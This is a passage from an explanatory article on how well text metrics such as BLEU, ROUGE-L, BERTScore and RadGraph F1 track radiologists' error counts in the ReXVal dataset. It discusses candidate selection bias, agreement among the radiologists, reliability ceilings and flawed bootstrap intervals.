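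Their other reason is that the reports a metric scores highest show which errors it fails to penalize. For example, if the archive held only the two invented candidates from the previous section, BLEU would retrieve the one with the effusion on the wrong side instead of the correct paraphrase. The radiologists would count a location error in the retrieved report. Frequent errors of this kind would show that BLEU does not penalize wrong locations enough. The same counts for reports retrieved with the other three metrics would show whether those metrics do better.

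This works well for finding a metric's blind spots. It is less suited to measuring how well the metric would score a model's output, because the candidates differ from model output in several ways.

### Real reports of other patients

Schwartz and colleagues state plainly that the candidates are real reports of other patients, not the output of report generators. Readers can easily miss this because the dataset's documentation calls the candidates "generated" reports and explains further down that "generating" them meant retrieving them. Harvard Medical School's *How Good Is That AI-Penned Radiology Report?*, a news item on the study for which the dataset was built, also says the metrics failed to reliably identify errors in "AI reports".

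A radiologist wrote each candidate report from a real patient's image. The candidate may well be correct for that patient, and its errors are differences between that patient and the one whose report it is compared with. For example, if a candidate says "larger than yesterday", it refers to an earlier image of the patient it was written for.

Models can make some of the same mistakes, such as comparing an image with others they weren't given. But they can also repeat a sentence, contradict themselves or combine findings that rarely occur together. Radiologists seldom do these things, so ReXVal contains few examples of them. Only tests on model-written reports can show how well a metric detects these errors.

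ReXVal includes only impressions, but many models write the findings, which are usually longer. As the BERTScore example showed, one wrong word lowers the average much less in a long report than in a short one. A metric that averages over all words could therefore track error counts fairly well on impressions but change too little in response to the same errors in a full report.

### Each metric meets its own choices

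ReXVal tests BLEU, BERTScore, CheXbert similarity and RadGraph F1 on 200 candidate reports, and each of these metrics was used to select 50 of them. For each study, the candidate selected with BLEU has the highest BLEU score in the whole archive, so BLEU can never rank another candidate above it. That candidate appears in three of the six pairs formed by the study's four candidates. Over 50 studies, the selection therefore fixes BLEU's order in advance, apart from ties, for 150 of the 300 pairs that compare reports on the same study. BLEU's order is correct for these pairs only if the report selected with BLEU also has fewer errors than the other one.

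That is difficult because picking the highest-scoring report out of 185,538 tends to select one that the metric overrates. The report with the highest BLEU score may say the same thing as the reference, or it may share much of the wording but differ on an important detail. The reports selected using BLEU, or any of the other three metrics, will therefore tend to contain more errors than their scores suggest.

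None of the candidates were chosen using ROUGE-L, CheXbert F1 or the LLM-based scorers, so these metrics have less of this handicap. ROUGE-L probably has some of it, since it rewards shared wording much as BLEU does. If a newer metric follows the ReXVal counts more closely than BLEU or BERTScore, part of its lead may come from the way the candidates were chosen, but we can't tell how much from ReXVal alone. A fairer comparison would test each metric without the candidates chosen using it, or use candidates chosen without any metric.

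### A narrow range of quality

Every candidate is among the best matches in a large archive, so most are fairly good. The radiologists counted an average of about 1.6 errors per candidate, including both significant and insignificant errors. Yu and colleagues list this as a limitation because the dataset may not represent generated reports that differ a lot from their references.

A narrow range of quality can lower a correlation even if the metric works equally well throughout. Take eight invented reports with 0 to 7 errors, and a metric that always confuses neighbours but never makes a larger mistake:

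| Report | Errors | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.8 |
| B | 1 | 0.9 |
| C | 2 | 0.6 |
| D | 3 | 0.7 |
| E | 4 | 0.4 |
| F | 5 | 0.5 |
| G | 6 | 0.2 |
| H | 7 | 0.3 |

The eight reports form 28 pairs. The metric orders 24 of them correctly and four wrongly (A–B, C–D, E–F and G–H), so Kendall's tau is (24 − 4) / 28, or 0.71.

Now suppose a dataset includes only the four best reports, A to D. They form six pairs, and the metric still gets A–B and C–D wrong. Tau falls to (4 − 2) / 6, or 0.33. Pearson's r, with its sign reversed, falls from 0.90 to 0.60. The four reports' scores and error counts haven't changed. Both correlations are lower because the dataset no longer contains easy pairs, such as A and H, which the metric orders correctly.

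A metric can therefore have a modest correlation on ReXVal and still reliably separate good reports from terrible ones. But the difficult pairs matter most to developers who want to know whether a new model is slightly better than the last one, so the low figure may be more relevant to them.

Researchers often pool all 200 candidates, which also raises correlations because it rewards a metric for telling easy studies from hard ones. Schwartz and colleagues found that the pooled error counts correlate with report length at a tau-b of 0.546. If there were no ties, a program could order 77% of pairs correctly by always ranking the shorter report as better, without using the reference. A metric can gain from this if its scores also tend to fall as reports get longer. To remove the effect, Schwartz and colleagues compare only reports on the same study.

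The narrow range and the differences between studies thus have opposite effects on tau, and it is hard to tell how large each effect is. A tau from the pooled data is best read as a description of these particular 200 reports. The reports also provide less independent evidence than 200 unrelated reports would, because the four candidates for each study share one reference. An unusually long or vague reference affects all four. Schwartz and colleagues therefore resample whole studies, of which there are only 50, when they estimate the uncertainty of their results.

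### What the radiologists did not judge or record

The radiologists compared only texts, and Schwartz and colleagues point out that such a comparison cannot reveal a finding that both the reference and the candidate omit. If the X-ray shows a small nodule that neither report mentions, the radiologists would count no error for it, and a metric would agree with them by giving a high score. The same applies to a nodule that the reference mentions in the findings but not in the impression, since the dataset includes only the impression.

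The radiologists also left no explanation of their counts. Each row in the data file lists the study, the candidate report, the radiologist, the error category, whether the errors were significant, and how many there were. If two radiologists each counted one false finding, the file doesn't show whether they meant the same statement. Li and colleagues object that later metrics cannot learn from such data why an error mattered. A metric fitted to the counts might learn that reports with certain features tend to have more errors marked significant, but not whether a radiologist was thinking of a missed diagnosis or an unnecessary follow-up scan. Li and colleagues' own dataset includes an explanation with each judgment of significance.

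Explanations would also have helped readers interpret disagreements, since the six radiologists often gave the same report different error counts. Without explanations, it is hard to tell whether a radiologist overlooked an error, put it in another category or thought it too trivial to enter.

Finally, the six radiologists were co-investigators of the study. Yu and colleagues give this in their ethics statement as the reason the study did not need review board approval. The team had also proposed one of the four metrics, RadGraph F1, and so had a stake in it. Hiding the source of each candidate and shuffling the order made it hard to favour a metric, even unintentionally, but did less to address shared habits of judgment. Radiologists who helped to plan a study may have a more uniform idea of what counts as an error than six who are new to the categories, so outside radiologists might have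 disagreed with one another even more.

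## How far do radiologists agree with one another about errors?

The six ReXVal radiologists read the same 200 pairs of reports under the same instructions, but they often counted different numbers of errors. When a metric disagrees with their counts, some of the disagreement may come from differences among the radiologists. How much depends on how closely the six agree and on the effect of averaging their counts.

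### Agreement by category

Li and colleagues measured agreement as the Pearson correlation between two radiologists' error counts, averaged over all 15 pairs of the six radiologists. They calculated this average separately for each error category, for significant and insignificant errors, and for the 50 candidates retrieved with each of the four metrics. The table shows the lowest, highest and mean of the four results in each category.

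| Error category | Significant: range | Mean | Insignificant: range | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False finding | 0.32 to 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.16 to 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Omitted finding | 0.41 to 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.21 to 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Wrong location | 0.23 to 0.42 | 0.34 | −0.03 to 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Wrong severity | 0.24 to 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Added comparison | 0.12 to 0.43 | 0.30 | −0.06 to 0.00 | −0.03 |
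| Omitted comparison | 0.12 to 0.41 | 0.28 | −0.03 to 0.27 | 0.15 |

The radiologists agreed moderately on significant false and omitted findings, and less on everything else. For insignificant errors, eight of the 24 correlations were slightly negative, so in those cases one radiologist's count did not help predict another's.

Correlations can also be near zero when errors are rare. Suppose two radiologists read 50 reports and each finds a single insignificant error, but in different reports. Their counts match on 48 of the 50 reports, yet the correlation (r) is −0.02. If both had found one error in the same report, r would be 1.

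Ostmeier and colleagues instead measured how far each radiologist's count was from the mean of all six. For significant omitted comparisons, each radiologist's average distance was only 0.08 to 0.18. For false findings it was 0.28 to 0.67, even though the correlations there are higher. The low correlations for comparisons therefore mean that these counts are a poor basis for ranking reports, not that the radiologists disagreed about most reports.

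Two radiologists' total counts of significant errors in the same report differed by 0.83 on average, across all error categories. That is a lot when the average candidate report has about 1.6 errors, significant and insignificant combined. The average difference was 0.50 for the pair who agreed most and 1.37 for the pair who agreed least. The radiologist who disagreed most with the other five differed from them by 1.04 on average.

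Ostmeier and colleagues also found that each radiologist's counts differed from the mean by more than chance would explain, which suggests that some were habitually stricter than others. Differences between radiologists affect the ranking of reports when they vary from report to report, but consistent strictness has little effect. If one radiologist always counts one more error than another, they never give the same number, but they put the reports in the same order, and both r and Kendall's tau are 1.

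Ostmeier and colleagues report how closely pairs of radiologists agree on rank order, with taus of 0.41 to 0.60 in one place and 0.48 to 0.64 in another. Their results table gives a much higher figure for agreement between experts, 0.81, but they don't explain how they calculated it.

### What averaging does

Li and colleagues conclude from their correlations that the radiologists lack consensus, so a high correlation with the radiologists' error counts is not enough to show that a metric is clinically sound. But researchers usually compare a metric with the average of the six counts, which is steadier than any one radiologist's count.

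To see why, think of each count as the sum of two parts:

count = part shared by all radiologists + personal deviation

If the radiologists' personal deviations are independent, the correlation between two radiologists equals the shared part's fraction of the variance. With a pairwise correlation of 0.45, close to the figures for significant false and omitted findings, 45% of the variance is shared and 55% is personal. Averaging six radiologists' counts does not change the shared part, which is the same in all six, but the deviations partly cancel and their variance falls to a sixth, from 0.55 to 0.09. The shared part then makes up 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.09), or 83%, of the average's variance.

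This percentage is the reliability of the average. The Spearman-Brown formula gives it for any number of radiologists k and any pairwise correlation r:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Even a metric that captured the shared part perfectly would not match the average exactly, because the average still contains some of the radiologists' personal deviations. Its Pearson correlation with the average would be the square root of the reliability, √0.83, or 0.91. This is the highest correlation possible for a metric that cannot predict those deviations.

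| Correlation between two radiologists | Reliability of the average of six | Ceiling against the average of six | Ceiling against one radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.77 |

The average can therefore be fairly stable even when pairs of radiologists agree only moderately. No metric could correlate highly with counts that were mostly noise, so a high correlation is evidence that the metric follows something the radiologists' judgments share. Li and colleagues' objection is stronger for the rarer categories, because at a pairwise correlation of 0.12, more than half the variance of the average is still noise, and at a correlation of zero, averaging doesn't help at all.

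Averaging over more radiologists also makes error counts more reliable. Schwartz and colleagues, whose readers also saw the X-ray, report a reliability of 0.21 for one reader's error counts and 0.35 for the average of two. By the formula, the average of six equally consistent readers would reach 0.61. Error counts from datasets with only one or two readers per report are therefore much noisier than ReXVal's.

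Most tests on ReXVal use total error counts. For these totals, 0.45 is probably too low an estimate of the pairwise correlation between radiologists, because a total doesn't change when two radiologists put the same error in different categories. The pairwise taus of 0.48 to 0.64 also suggest a higher r, since r is usually larger than tau on the same data.

If scores and error counts followed bell curves, a ceiling of 0.91 for r would correspond to a ceiling of 0.73 for tau. Ostmeier and colleagues found a higher tau, 0.79, between GPT-4's total error counts and the radiologists'. If the pairwise correlation between radiologists were 0.60, the ceiling for tau would be 0.80, just above that result. Error counts don't follow bell curves, so this comparison is only approximate, but it suggests that 0.91 is a cautious estimate of the ceiling for r rather than a fixed limit.

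### Pairwise agreement is not the ceiling

Ostmeier and colleagues describe the agreement between experts as an upper bound for their scorer, GREEN. It isn't one if the scorer's target is an average. With a pairwise correlation of 0.45, the same calculation gives these values:

| Comparison | Pearson's r |
|---|---|
| One radiologist with another | 0.45 |
| One radiologist with the average of the other five | 0.60 |
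| One radiologist with the average of all six | 0.74 |
| A perfect metric with the average of all six | 0.91 |

A metric that correlates with the average at 0.55 would exceed the pairwise figure of 0.45, but it would still predict the average less well than a typical radiologist does. A fair test would compare both the metric and a radiologist with the same average, calculated without that radiologist's own counts. Including those counts partly compares the radiologist with themselves and raises the correlation from 0.60 to 0.74. The unexplained 0.81 could come from a similar calculation. Its source matters because later papers use 0.81 as a benchmark for metrics.

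### What averaging cannot repair

The ceiling calculation assumes that the radiologists' deviations are independent, about equally large and unrelated to the shared part. Independence is the most doubtful of these assumptions, because Yu and colleagues gave their six co-investigators the same instructions. The formula counts any habits the six shared as part of what a metric should measure.

Suppose the radiologists tend to overlook small changes when a candidate repeats most of the reference's wording, and that real errors account for 0.35 of the 0.45 shared variance and this bias for the other 0.10. Averaging six counts reduces the variance from personal deviations to 0.09 but leaves the variance from the bias at 0.10. A metric that measured only the real errors would then correlate with the average at √(0.35 / 0.54), or 0.80. A less accurate metric with the same bias as the radiologists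 could reach 0.91. Recruiting more radiologists with that bias wouldn't change which metric scores higher.

The shared part also includes differences between studies, which raise agreement between radiologists just as they raise a metric's pooled tau. Li and colleagues computed each correlation over 50 candidates, each for a different study, so none of the correlations measures how well two radiologists agree on which of two candidates for the same study is worse.

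Averaging also can't settle what "clinically significant" means. Suppose a candidate report omits a small area of collapsed lung. Three of six radiologists consider the omission significant because the patient has a fever, and the other three consider it harmless, so the average is 0.5 significant errors. Another candidate omits a fracture that all six would consider significant, but three of them overlook the omission, so the average is again 0.5. A metric that followed the average perfectly would give both candidates the same score, even though the radiologists would disagree only about the importance of the first omission.

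In the first case, the 0.5 is a fairly precise estimate of how opinion divides among radiologists like these six, but not of how much the omission matters to the patient. Six other radiologists, at a different hospital or with a more explicit definition, could produce a different but equally stable average.

Li and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds, though low pairwise agreement is not the best reason for it. A high correlation with the radiologists' average shows that a metric tracks what these radiologists had in common, which may differ from clinical importance. Li and colleagues' alternative is to test metrics on reports rewritten to contain known errors.

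### Two radiologists on each of 300 CT reports

In *RadMatch*, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) provide newer evidence about significance. They built MetricEval-BodyCT, a dataset of 100 reference CT reports from several US centres, 50 on the chest and 50 on the abdomen and pelvis, with three candidate reports for each.

The language model Claude Opus 4.8 created the candidate reports by rewriting each reference in a different reporting style and inserting between zero and seven planned errors, all intended to be clinically significant. The three candidates for a study have the same style and similar lengths, so they differ mainly in their errors.

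Two of four board-certified radiologists independently compared each candidate with its reference, without knowing which errors the model had inserted. They recorded each error's category and line, and whether it was significant, meaning it would change the patient's treatment or follow-up. They also ranked the three candidates for each study. In 600 readings they recorded 1,582 errors (2.6 per reading), of which 57% were false findings.

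In the table, tau-b compares the two radiologists who read each candidate, and the 95% interval shows the uncertainty from having only 100 studies.

| Judgment | Tau-b | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 0.69 | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Significant errors | 0.40 | 0.31 to 0.49 |
| Ranking by faithfulness to the reference | 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.75 |
| Ranking by how well the impression answers the clinical question | 0.67 | 0.58 to 0.74 |
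| False findings | 0.82 | 0.77 to 0.86 |
| Omitted findings | 0.66 | 0.54 to 0.77 |
| Wrong measurements | 0.82 | 0.65 to 0.94 |
| Wrong degree of certainty | 0.59 | 0.48 to 0.69 |
| Wrong or missing comparisons | 0.42 | −0.02 to 0.69 |

The radiologists agreed much better about how many errors a report contained than about how many were significant. Part of the gap may be because they marked only 29% of the errors as significant, fewer than one per reading, and small counts leave more room for chance. But wrong measurements were far rarer than significant errors, and the radiologists agreed on those at 0.82, so raters can evidently agree well on small counts when it is clear what to count.

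The threshold for significance seems to be a larger part of the problem. The radiologists agreed closely on the number of false findings but rated 71% of them insignificant, although every inserted error was supposed to be significant. For example, if a candidate report adds a small kidney cyst, both radiologists can easily see that the reference doesn't mention it, but whether the cyst would lead to another scan is a matter of judgment.

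The study design probably explains some of the agreement on all errors, because the candidates varied much more in quality than those in ReXVal, and a wide range raises tau. Radiologists counted an average of 0.1 errors per reading in candidates with no inserted errors and 4.2 in those with five to seven. The number of inserted errors alone agreed with the radiologists' totals at 0.70, about as well as the radiologists agreed with each other. The wide range should also have raised agreement on significant errors, yet that was only 0.40.

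Corbière and colleagues compare metrics with each radiologist separately and use the radiologists' agreement with each other, 0.40, as a reference level. As with ReXVal, a metric can score above this level. If two radiologists' counts had a Pearson correlation of 0.40, a perfect metric could correlate with either of them at √0.40, or about 0.63. The paper's own LLM-based scorer, with a tau of 0.45, can therefore exceed the radiologists' agreement and still have room to improve.

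Corbière and colleagues also report higher agreement on significance in RadPref, a set of 200 chest X-ray candidates on which three chest radiologists marked errors. Agreement between pairs of these radiologists averaged 0.77 for significant errors and 0.89 for all errors. Agreement was again lower for significant errors, but the gap was much smaller. One possible reason is that the RadPref radiologists labelled false and missing findings with more concrete terms, such as "urgent" and "actionable". Another is that the two candidates for each reference came from different language models and may have differed more obviously in quality.

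## Which metrics follow the ReXVal error counts most closely?

ROUGE-L, RadGraph F1 and BERTScore follow the ReXVal error counts about equally well, with a Kendall's tau of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 in most calculations. BLEU usually does worse, and the results for CheXbert vary widely. A tau of 0.5 is well above chance but well below the limit of about 0.7 to 0.8 set by the radiologists' disagreements with each other. The best metrics differ only slightly, and much of the apparent ranking depends on how researchers calculate the scores and which reports they compare.

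### The original comparison

Yu and colleagues tested four metrics, first in a 2022 preprint and then in an August 2023 paper in the journal *Patterns*. Harvard Medical School's news item on the paper called current scoring systems "good but not great". *FineRadScore* (Huang, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) quotes the 2023 results for a test set of 40 of the 200 reports. The table shows those results next to the preprint's results for all 200.

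| Metric | 2023 tau, 40 reports | 95% interval | Preprint tau, all errors | Preprint tau, significant errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXbert similarity | 0.537 | 0.330 to 0.717 | 0.457 | 0.418 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.528 | 0.357 to 0.687 | 0.463 | 0.459 |
| BERTScore | 0.505 | 0.273 to 0.671 | 0.500 | 0.496 |
| BLEU | 0.414 | 0.156 to 0.635 | 0.459 | 0.445 |

Yu and colleagues fitted their composite metric, RadCliQ, on other ReXVal reports and tested it on the 40 reports, where it reached 0.615. Huang and colleagues compare scores with total error counts, so the preprint's column for all errors is the closer match to the 2023 figures.

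CheXbert similarity ranked last in the preprint and first among these four metrics in 2023. The change in rank means little with only 40 reports. The interval for CheXbert similarity contains the taus of the other three metrics, and so does the interval for BLEU, which now ranks last.

In the preprint, every metric agrees slightly less well with the count of clinically significant errors than with the count of all errors. The drop is 0.004 for BERTScore and RadGraph F1, 0.014 for BLEU and 0.039 for CheXbert similarity. We would expect the opposite from a metric that was especially good at detecting significant errors. The drops are too small to show that any metric is worse at detecting them, but these results give no sign that the two medical metrics, RadGraph F1 and CheXbert similarity, have an advantage.

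### The preprint's narrow intervals

The 95% intervals in the preprint are narrower than 50 studies can support, so they do not establish that BERTScore follows the counts of significant errors more closely than RadGraph F1. BERTScore's tau for these errors is 0.496, with an interval from 0.493 to 0.498, while the interval for RadGraph F1 runs from 0.456 to 0.461. Yu and colleagues treated a difference as statistically significant if the intervals did not overlap, and these do not.

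The intervals come from a bootstrap. A program draws 50 studies at random from the 50 in the dataset, allowing repeats, and recalculates tau. It does this 1,000 times. If the 1,000 taus have a standard deviation of s, then

95% interval for tau ≈ tau ± 1.96 × s

This is the interval a reader needs, because it shows how much tau might have differed with another 50 studies. A program can also calculate an interval for the average of the 1,000 taus:

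95% interval for the average ≈ average ± 1.96 × s / √1000

The second interval is about 32 times narrower, and it only measures how precisely the program calculated the average. Running 100,000 resamples would make it another ten times narrower without adding any reports.

The preprint's intervals are about as wide as the second formula predicts. Ostmeier and colleagues tested several metrics on the same 200 reports and found intervals of 0.07 to 0.09 on either side of tau. Dividing these by √1000 gives 0.002 to 0.003, the same range as in the preprint. The preprint doesn't describe such a division, so this explanation is an inference. But narrowing an ordinary interval from 0.08 to 0.003 on either side would take about 700 times as many studies, or some 35,000.

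Later studies also found wider intervals. Huang and colleagues tested their own LLM-based scorer with the 2023 paper's bootstrap method, again using 1,000 resamples. With GPT-4 as the underlying model, the scorer's tau was 0.70 on both the 40 test reports (interval 0.52 to 0.84) and all 200 reports (0.63 to 0.76). Corbière and colleagues resampled whole studies and found an interval of about 0.73 to 0.84 for their scorer's tau of 0.79. The 2023 intervals in the table above are also wide, so the problem appears to be limited to the preprint.

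With a more realistic margin of 0.08 on either side, the preprint's intervals for significant errors would be about 0.42 to 0.58 for BERTScore, 0.38 to 0.54 for RadGraph F1 and 0.34 to 0.50 for CheXbert similarity. These intervals overlap, so the preprint does not establish which of these metrics is best.

One metric can be better than another even when the intervals for their taus overlap. Both metrics score the same reports, so a resample with many hard-to-rank reports is likely to lower both taus, and the difference between them can vary less than either tau. A better test would calculate both taus in every resample and check whether the interval for their difference includes zero. The published tables give only a separate interval for each metric, so readers can't tell how certain the small differences are.

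### The same reports, different results

Other researchers have since recalculated the correlations on all 200 reports, usually to show that a new metric does better. *ReFINE* (2024) and *Image-aware Evaluation of Generated Medical Reports* (2024) give results for older metrics. The table below shows the lowest and highest values across these two papers, the preprint, and Ostmeier and colleagues' results table. The preprint's values are for all errors.

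| Metric | Lowest tau | Source | Highest tau | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.345 | *ReFINE* and *Image-aware Evaluation of Generated Medical Reports* | 0.459 | Yu and colleagues |
| ROUGE-L | 0.491 | *ReFINE* | 0.56 | Ostmeier and colleagues |
| BERTScore | 0.49 | Ostmeier and colleagues | 0.507 | *ReFINE* |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.463 | Yu and colleagues | 0.57 | Ostmeier and colleagues |

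Everyone used the same reports and the same radiologists, so these differences must come from the calculations rather than from sampling. Possible sources include the version of the metric, its settings or the choice of error count.

The reported values for BLEU probably differ because the papers used different versions of it. Yu and colleagues used BLEU-2, while the two papers with the lowest value used BLEU-4. An impression may be only a sentence or two long, so a candidate can easily share no four-word sequence with the reference. Its BLEU-4 is then zero, or close to zero with smoothing, whether it has one error or five. Ostmeier and colleagues call their version just BLEU, but their tau of 0.35 suggests that they also used BLEU-4.

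RadGraph F1's agreement with the error counts is less clear because Ostmeier and colleagues report two values for it. Their table gives a tau of 0.57 (interval 0.49 to 0.63), but their text gives 0.47 (interval 0.39 to 0.55). The intervals also differ, so a single mistyped digit can't explain the discrepancy. The lower value is close to the preprint's 0.463, which Yu and colleagues obtained using the average of the entity and relation scores. The higher value might come from one of the later versions by Delbrouck and colleagues, whose paper Ostmeier and colleagues cite for the metric. RadGraph F1 is level with ROUGE-L (0.56) if its tau is 0.57, but behind both ROUGE-L and BERTScore if it is 0.47. Whether extracting medical content appears to help at all therefore depends on which value is used.

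Claims that a new metric is the best also depend on these calculations. *RaTEScore* (2024) reports that its metric, which compares medical entities, reached a tau of 0.527, "surpassing all existing metrics". Its comparison included ROUGE and RadGraph F1, which both score above 0.527 in Ostmeier and colleagues' table. Each paper's calculations may be correct, but a developer who picks the highest number from several papers may be choosing a more favourable implementation rather than a better metric.

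The *ReFINE* paper also gives p-values, such as about two in a trillion for BLEU-4. That is strong evidence that BLEU-4's correlation with the error counts isn't zero, but it doesn't show whether BLEU-4 is better or worse than another metric. The tau values are more useful for that comparison. If there are no ties, BLEU-4's tau of 0.345 means it puts 67% of pairs in the right order, compared with 75% for BERTScore, which has a tau of 0.507.

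### Four groups of fifty

Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, compared the metrics more uniformly. They calculated every metric except their own with the RadEval toolkit and compared the scores with counts of significant errors only. They divided the 200 candidates into four groups of 50, according to the metric that had retrieved them, instead of pooling them. Each cell in the table gives tau and its 95% interval. GREEN is an LLM-based scorer and appears only for comparison.

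| Metric | Retrieved with CheXbert | Retrieved with BERTScore | Retrieved with RadGraph | Retrieved with BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.58 (0.44 to 0.71) | 0.54 (0.37 to 0.70) | 0.54 (0.38 to 0.67) | 0.67 (0.52 to 0.79) |
| RadGraph | 0.41 (0.19 to 0.61) | 0.54 (0.36 to 0.68) | 0.59 (0.46 to 0.71) | 0.64 (0.50 to 0.75) |
| BERTScore | 0.52 (0.35 to 0.67) | 0.49 (0.30 to 0.66) | 0.46 (0.29 to 0.61) | 0.58 (0.41 to 0.72) |
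| BLEU | 0.49 (0.30 to 0.65) | 0.36 (0.16 to 0.54) | 0.13 (0.09 to 0.34) | 0.52 (0.34 to 0.68) |
| CheXbert | 0.46 (0.26 to 0.63) | 0.30 (0.08 to 0.51) | 0.29 (0.08 to 0.48) | 0.18 (0.05 to 0.40) |
| GREEN | 0.62 (0.46 to 0.75) | 0.67 (0.54 to 0.78) | 0.62 (0.48 to 0.74) | 0.70 (0.55 to 0.83) |

The lower bounds for BLEU on the reports retrieved with RadGraph (0.09) and for CheXbert on those retrieved with BLEU (0.05) are probably missing minus signs. With minus signs, both intervals would be about as wide as the others and lie more evenly around tau. They would also include zero, so the metric might have no relation to the error counts in these two cases.

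Averaged over the four groups, tau is 0.65 for GREEN, 0.58 for ROUGE-L, 0.55 for RadGraph, 0.51 for BERTScore, 0.38 for BLEU and 0.31 for CheXbert. ROUGE-L does as well as or better than RadGraph in three of the four groups. Its lead among the older metrics is surprising, since it contains no medical knowledge and doesn't recognize synonyms.

The lead is small, however. If there are no ties, the difference of 0.07 between ROUGE-L and BERTScore means that ROUGE-L correctly orders about 43 more of the 1,225 pairs in a group, or 3.5%. The intervals for ROUGE-L, RadGraph and BERTScore overlap in every group, usually by a lot, and all three always overlap with GREEN's. ROUGE-L is ahead of BERTScore in all four groups, but these results aren't independent because the groups share the same 50 reference reports.

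A few differences are large enough that the intervals don't overlap. On the reports retrieved with BLEU, the upper end of CheXbert's interval is 0.40, below the intervals for ROUGE-L, RadGraph and BERTScore. On those retrieved with RadGraph, the upper end of BLEU's interval is 0.34, below the intervals for ROUGE-L and RadGraph. The results therefore support a rough division into three stronger metrics (ROUGE-L, RadGraph and BERTScore) and two weaker ones (BLEU and CheXbert), but not a ranking of the stronger three.

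Baharoon and colleagues also calculated Pearson's r, which divides the metrics the same way. Its average over the four groups is 0.68 for ROUGE-L, 0.65 for RadGraph, 0.63 for BERTScore, 0.50 for BLEU and 0.34 for CheXbert.

The CheXbert results need more caution than the others because Baharoon and colleagues' table labels the metric only "CheXbert", which could mean CheXbert F1 or CheXbert similarity. If it is F1, ties would probably be common, and the low values would not contradict the preprint's 0.418 for similarity.

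Baharoon and colleagues had an interest in showing that their own metric, CRIMSON, beats the older ones. Its score reaches a tau of 0.61 to 0.71 in the four groups. But they had no obvious reason to favour ROUGE-L over RadGraph or BERTScore, so their ranking of the older metrics is less likely to be biased.

### Why ROUGE-L does better than BLEU

ROUGE-L and BLEU both compare words, but ROUGE-L follows the error counts more closely in every group. Omissions may explain the difference, because they lower recall, which ROUGE-L F1 includes and BLEU does not.

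An experiment by Corbière and colleagues suggests that omissions matter a great deal on ReXVal, and that a metric that largely ignores them is at a disadvantage. Their LLM-based scorer normally counts both findings that the candidate misses and findings that the reference doesn't support, and reaches a tau of 0.79. Tau fell to 0.73 when they counted only the missed findings, and to 0.50 when they counted only the unsupported ones.

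The dataset may also favor ROUGE-L. All the candidates are impressions that radiologists dictated at the same hospital, where certain phrases recur constantly. If two such impressions use different words, they may well describe different findings. Different wording would be a weaker sign of different findings if a program wrote the candidates in its own style, because more of the differences would be harmless.

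### Why the order changes with the group

No metric does worst on its own group, even though a metric tends to overrate the reports retrieved with it. BLEU and CheXbert have their highest tau on their own groups, RadGraph has its second highest and BERTScore its third highest.

The reason may be that each group contains only one candidate per study, so a metric is tested only on ranking candidates for different studies, not on choosing between the report it retrieved and another report for the same study. Even the best available score helps with this ranking, because it partly measures how unusual the patient's report is, which helps to predict the number of errors. A common reference has exact copies in the archive, with a BLEU score of 1 and no errors. For an unusual reference, the best match might score 0.4 and contain several errors. Yu and colleagues found an average BLEU score of 0.57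 for the best matches to the archive's test reports, which is low enough to allow such differences.

BLEU's low tau on the reports retrieved with RadGraph may have to do with paraphrases. Take the earlier reference, "Small right pleural effusion. No pneumothorax.", and a new candidate: "A small pleural effusion is present on the right. There is no pneumothorax." An ideal program would extract the same entities and relations from both, so the candidate would get a perfect RadGraph F1. The word-based scores are much lower:

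| Metric | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | √(6/13 × 2/12) | 0.28 |
| BLEU-4 | No matching run of three or four words | 0 |
| ROUGE-L | 2 × 5 / (6 + 13) | 0.53 |

A search with RadGraph F1 can retrieve a candidate that is worded quite differently from the reference. When there are many such candidates, a low BLEU score may reflect a harmless paraphrase as easily as an error. ROUGE-L penalizes paraphrases less because it allows other words between the matching ones. Candidates retrieved with BLEU are already worded much like the reference, so a remaining difference is more likely to affect the meaning.

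RadGraph F1 has its lowest tau, 0.41, on the reports retrieved with CheXbert. These reports were the closest matches on information about 14 broad labels, but they can still use different terms for size, position or appearance. RadGraph F1 counts many of these differences as mismatches, whether or not they matter. This might explain the low tau, but so might chance, since the interval runs from 0.19 to 0.61.

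CheXbert's correlation of 0.18 on the reports retrieved with BLEU is harder to explain. The radiologists counted more false findings in this group than in those retrieved with BERTScore or RadGraph, and a labeller should detect at least some of them. The false findings may often lie outside the 14 labels, or the score may have too many ties, but we can't tell which from the published correlations.

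### Counts and proportions

Part of the gap between the metrics and the radiologists has nothing to do with noticing errors. The radiologists' result is a count, while BLEU-2, ROUGE-L and RadGraph F1 measure something close to a proportion. The two can rank reports differently even if everyone agrees about every error:

| | Findings in the reference | Correct in the candidate | Errors | Share correct |
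|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short report | 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Long report | 10 | 8 | 2 | 80% |

The short report has fewer errors, but the long one has a larger share of correct findings. A metric that measured this share perfectly would rank the long report higher, which is the wrong order under tau.

Results for GREEN show how much the form of a score can affect its agreement with radiologists. Ostmeier and colleagues used the same model output to calculate the GREEN score, which is a proportion, and the total number of errors. Against the radiologists' total counts, the GREEN score had a tau of 0.63 and the error count had a tau of 0.79. Some of this gap arises because the GREEN score leaves out insignificant errors, but dividing by the amount of content probably contributes too. Ostmeier and colleagues warn that comparing scores on such different scales may not be clinically optimal.

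The RaTEScore paper criticizes error counts for ignoring report length. A one-sentence report and a twenty-sentence report with the same number of errors get the same result, although the errors make up a much larger share of the short one. The paper proposes dividing the number of errors by the number that could have occurred. The count better reflects harm to the patient, because two serious mistakes are worse than one however many other sentences are correct, but the share may be more informative for judging how reliably a model writes.

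The distinction matters less when developers compare models on the same set of studies. Every model is then scored against the same references, so none benefits from shorter ones. A modest tau on ReXVal may therefore understate how well a proportion works for comparing models, though it doesn't show that any particular metric works well for this.

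## Which kinds of error does each metric miss?

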